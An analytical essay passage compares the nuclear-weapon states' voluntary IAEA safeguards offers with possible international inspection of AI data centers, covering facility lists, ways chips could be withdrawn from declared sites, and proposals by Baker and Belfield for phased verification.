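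The last column comes from Hiroshima for Peace, which cites the IAEA's annual report for 2019. The total is eleven facilities in five countries. These figures are about seven years old, and the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these states.

The United States must list its civil plants unless it finds a national-security reason to leave one off, while Russia and China list only the plants they choose. The British rule resembles the American one. The UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) quotes it from the 1978 agreement, and that agreement's replacement, published by the IAEA, keeps the same wording.

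France signed its agreement jointly with Euratom, as the IAEA's *Texto del Acuerdo de 27 de julio de 1978* (1981) records. Euratom also applies its own safeguards at French enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium fuel plants, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The table's count of three French facilities therefore understates how much international inspection France accepts.

The American, Soviet and Chinese texts all let the state add or remove facilities as it sees fit, and the IAEA can select only from the current list. The American and Soviet texts require the agency to use the same procedures at a selected plant as it would at a similar one in a state without nuclear weapons. The Chinese text refers only to the procedures in the agreement itself.

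### How the American list works

The US government reviews each civil facility and puts it on the eligible facility list if it finds no direct connection with national security. The list covers NRC-licensed sites and Department of Energy sites. According to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last reviewed in December 2020, the government has listed more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities since the agreement took effect. The 2019 update was still awaiting approval at the time.

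The IAEA has inspected about 5% of the listed facilities. The same page gives a total of twelve since 1980, while another NRC page gives thirteen between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five plants that made low-enriched fuel, and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium.

When the IAEA selects facilities, it must take account of a US duty not to discriminate between similar companies. If inspectors visited only one of two competing fuel plants, the inspected plant's owner could complain of the same disadvantage that the agreement was meant to prevent abroad.

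The United States can also take a selected facility off the list. It normally has to tell the IAEA in advance, giving the date of removal and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. In exceptional circumstances, it can remove the facility without advance notice.

The government can also withdraw material from a facility that stays on the list. Suppose a selected store holds 1,000 kg of uranium, and the government notifies the IAEA that it will send 300 kg to an unlisted site. Safeguards on the 300 kg end when the material leaves. The book inventory falls to 700 kg and inspectors find 700 kg, so the account balances, but the IAEA no longer knows what happens to the other 300 kg.

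The agency concludes each year that the material in selected facilities in the five states either remained in peaceful activities or was withdrawn by the state as its agreement permits.

### Reporting without routine inspection

The IAEA can also ask for reports on a listed US facility without putting it under full safeguards. Under the 1977 text, reproduced in FAS's *Protocol to the Agreement*, the United States must then provide design information and an initial report on the nuclear material. After that, it reports inventory changes and material balances by the same 30-day deadlines as a state without nuclear weapons.

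Four NRC-licensed facilities were reporting this way in 2020. The protocol does not provide for routine inspections of their material, but inspectors may visit to verify the design information if they give at least a week's notice. "Reporting without inspection" is therefore slightly misleading, since the IAEA can still check the buildings.

The IAEA can't tell whether a material balance is true without measuring the stock. But the reports list the sender and receiver of each batch, so the agency can still compare an American shipment with the report from the foreign plant that received it.

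The protocol also makes it easier to begin inspections later. If the IAEA selects a reporting facility for full safeguards, the arrangements already agreed carry over as far as they meet the main agreement's requirements. The agency can also move a facility from inspection to reporting.

### Three purposes, judged separately

The offers did best at their original purpose, which was to answer complaints about unequal treatment. They met that objection in principle but left the burden of inspection unequal. Inspectors visited American fuel plants, which compete with foreign ones for customers. But most listed American plants have never had an IAEA inspection, while similar plants in Germany or Japan must accept them regularly.

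They also gave the IAEA experience. Under the Soviet agreement, the agency is to pursue better safeguards techniques when it applies safeguards there. The facilities selected in the five states include enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are among the hardest to safeguard. Civil plants in these states are good places to test measuring instruments, but poor places to test whether inspectors can catch cheating, because a state that is allowed to have nuclear weapons has less reason to deceive inspectors at a civil plant.

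The offers could never show that a state had no military material elsewhere. All five states have such material, and the treaty does not forbid it. Even a perfect count at all eleven facilities would leave the size of the military stocks unknown. The gap is much smaller under an ordinary safeguards agreement, where the state must declare everything and inspectors can test whether the declaration is complete as well as correct.

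### A list without military data centers

Suppose a state offers a list of 40 commercial data centers that together hold 2 million AI chips, and leaves out its military and intelligence sites. An inspectorate selects five of them to inspect and asks the other 35 for reports. Chip makers' records show that the country has received 2.2 million chips that nobody has since exported or destroyed.

| Chips | Number | What the inspectorate could establish |
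|---|---|---|
| At the five inspected sites | 500,000 | That the chips are there and, with enough monitoring, how the operators use them |
| At the 35 reporting sites | 1,500,000 | What the operators declare, compared with chip makers' records |
| Delivered to the country but not listed | 200,000 | That the country received them |
| Smuggled in or made secretly | Unknown | Nothing |

The third row shows the most useful result of a partial list. Subtracting the listed chips from the chips delivered gives an estimate of how many the inspectorate can't see. Those 200,000 chips might belong to universities and small companies, or the army might have them all in one place. In ninety days, they could supply 432 million chip-hours, a hundred times as many as the 2,000-chip job discussed at the start would use.

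How much this matters depends on what the agreement limits. If it covers only what companies do, a list of every commercial site could be enough, as long as companies can't use the government's chips. If it limits the size of any training run in the country, the list leaves out the places where a government could most easily hide a larger one. A VOA avoids this problem because it isn't meant to limit the state's military stock.

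An American-type list would require a government to include every commercial data center unless it gave a national-security reason for leaving one out. The government would therefore have to decide to exclude each missing site, and satellite images might reveal some of the exclusions. A site's absence from a Soviet-type list would mean very little, because the government would list only the sites it chose.

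Reports from the other 35 sites would also be useful, because the inspectorate could compare the sites' serial numbers with one another and with chip makers' sales records. A week's notice would be acceptable for checking walls and power feeds but far too long for checking chips, since an operator could move hundreds of racks in that time.

### How chips could leave the list

A government that wanted more computing power outside the inspectorate's view would have several ways to get it:

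- It could have new chips delivered directly to an unlisted site, so they would never enter the account.
- It could move chips from a listed hall to an unlisted one. If ten racks left a hall of 7,200 Rubin chips, the account would correctly fall to 6,480.
- It could take the whole hall off the list, and 7,200 chips would leave the account without passing through a door.
- It could leave the chips where they were and reserve them for secret jobs, so that only their use disappeared from view.

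The nuclear texts permit close equivalents of the second and third. But much of what makes a civil nuclear plant valuable, such as the reactor, can't be moved, and a military programme would have to process ordinary reactor fuel extensively before using it in a bomb. By contrast, the same chips can train a commercial model one day and a military one the next.

An agreement could make these moves visible without forbidding them. The government could report the model and serial number of every chip that leaves the list, as the United States reports the quantity and composition of nuclear material when it removes a selected facility. The inspectorate would then have a running total of the chips withdrawn, and other governments could decide when that total was alarming.

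When the US agreement replaced older safeguards agreements, the United States and the IAEA had to keep at least as much material under safeguards as those agreements would have covered, with an equivalent composition. A similar rule could require a government that withdrew 7,200 Rubin chips to list other chips with the same total capacity, such as about 63,000 older H100s. This would stop the listed capacity from shrinking, but the unlisted stock could still grow.

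The declaration should also show any fast cable from a listed campus to an unlisted building, even if inspectors can't visit the other end.

### Baker's case for an incomplete start

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the main argument for accepting such gaps at first. Baker studied three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems failed, including the IAEA's early safeguards, which repeatedly missed undeclared plants.

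The strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Civil nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and eventually covered every nuclear facility in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which mattered more to them.

Baker concludes that governments should build a limited system for AI early, with powers and methods they can extend quickly once they have the political will. A small system would set legal precedents and let companies find out whether inspections disrupt their work or expose their secrets. He also wants researchers to develop secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without revealing what they compute. Without such methods, a larger system might remain unacceptable even if the small one worked well.

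His cases also weaken the argument that military sites must always stay off the list. The two superpowers exchanged information on where their nuclear weapons were based, under treaties that limited those weapons. A government might reveal a military data center if its rival did too, but it has little reason to include one in a voluntary offer.

Strong systems started as weak ones, but this doesn't show that weak systems usually become strong. The voluntary offers are a mixed example. According to Adams, all five nuclear-weapon states have since added an additional protocol, so their obligations did grow. But the US agreement has been in force for 46 years, and in 2019 the IAEA was safeguarding only one storage facility in the United States.

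The American list has the flexibility that Baker recommends, because the IAEA could select many more plants without a new treaty. But the agency has had no reason to spend the money, and the agreement's preamble calls for it to spend no more than the agreement's purpose requires. An AI agreement could address this by specifying in advance what would trigger more inspections, such as a site passing a certain size or a mismatch between chip makers' records and the list.

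The push to strengthen nuclear safeguards came after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Waiting for a similar shock with AI would be risky. If the capacity of the largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than tenfold in two years, and a gap in coverage that was tolerable at the start could by then be large enough for a leading training run.

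### Inspections in phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system might grow. He proposes an International AI Agency, which would reach data centers only in its last phase:

1. National AI safety institutes evaluate the most capable models.
2. The institutes share data and test models together.
3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
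4. The agency compares companies' published policies with the rules and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centers.

Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring features. That would protect trade secrets better than a full count, but the chips would first need to have those features.

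Belfield expects governments to resist inspections. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. He also notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to produce its template for inspections, and he presents data-center inspections as a long-term goal.

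A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part, because members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. It would begin with a register of chips, which could draw on reports from as few as six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow. Belfield thinks these would probably reveal diversion without checking every chip, because a large training run needs so many. This works only if auditors can visit every location in the register, and an intelligence agency would not let them into its buildings.

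Such an agreement could revive the complaint of the 1960s. Belfield warns that states might think it unfair that only some of them are allowed a powerful technology, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their supply. A natural response would be a voluntary offer, in which the United States lists its own commercial data centers and lets the agency inspect some of them. Importers could then see that American companies faced the same rules.

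Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. He cites general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to US chip controls, and American and allied fears of espionage. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up, but its members would learn nothing from inspections about data centers in China.

### Has any government made an offer?

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. A government can take part in such talks and report incidents without listing any of its data centers.

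As of December 2026, no government appears to have offered data centers for international inspection, but the search for such offers was limited and did not cover the outcome of the November exchange.

An offer to open some data centers to inspection would also need an inspectorate to accept it. AI has none comparable to the IAEA, which was already ten years old when the United States and the United Kingdom made their offers in 1967. Two governments could start without one by each listing a few commercial data centers and letting the other's inspectors visit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles.
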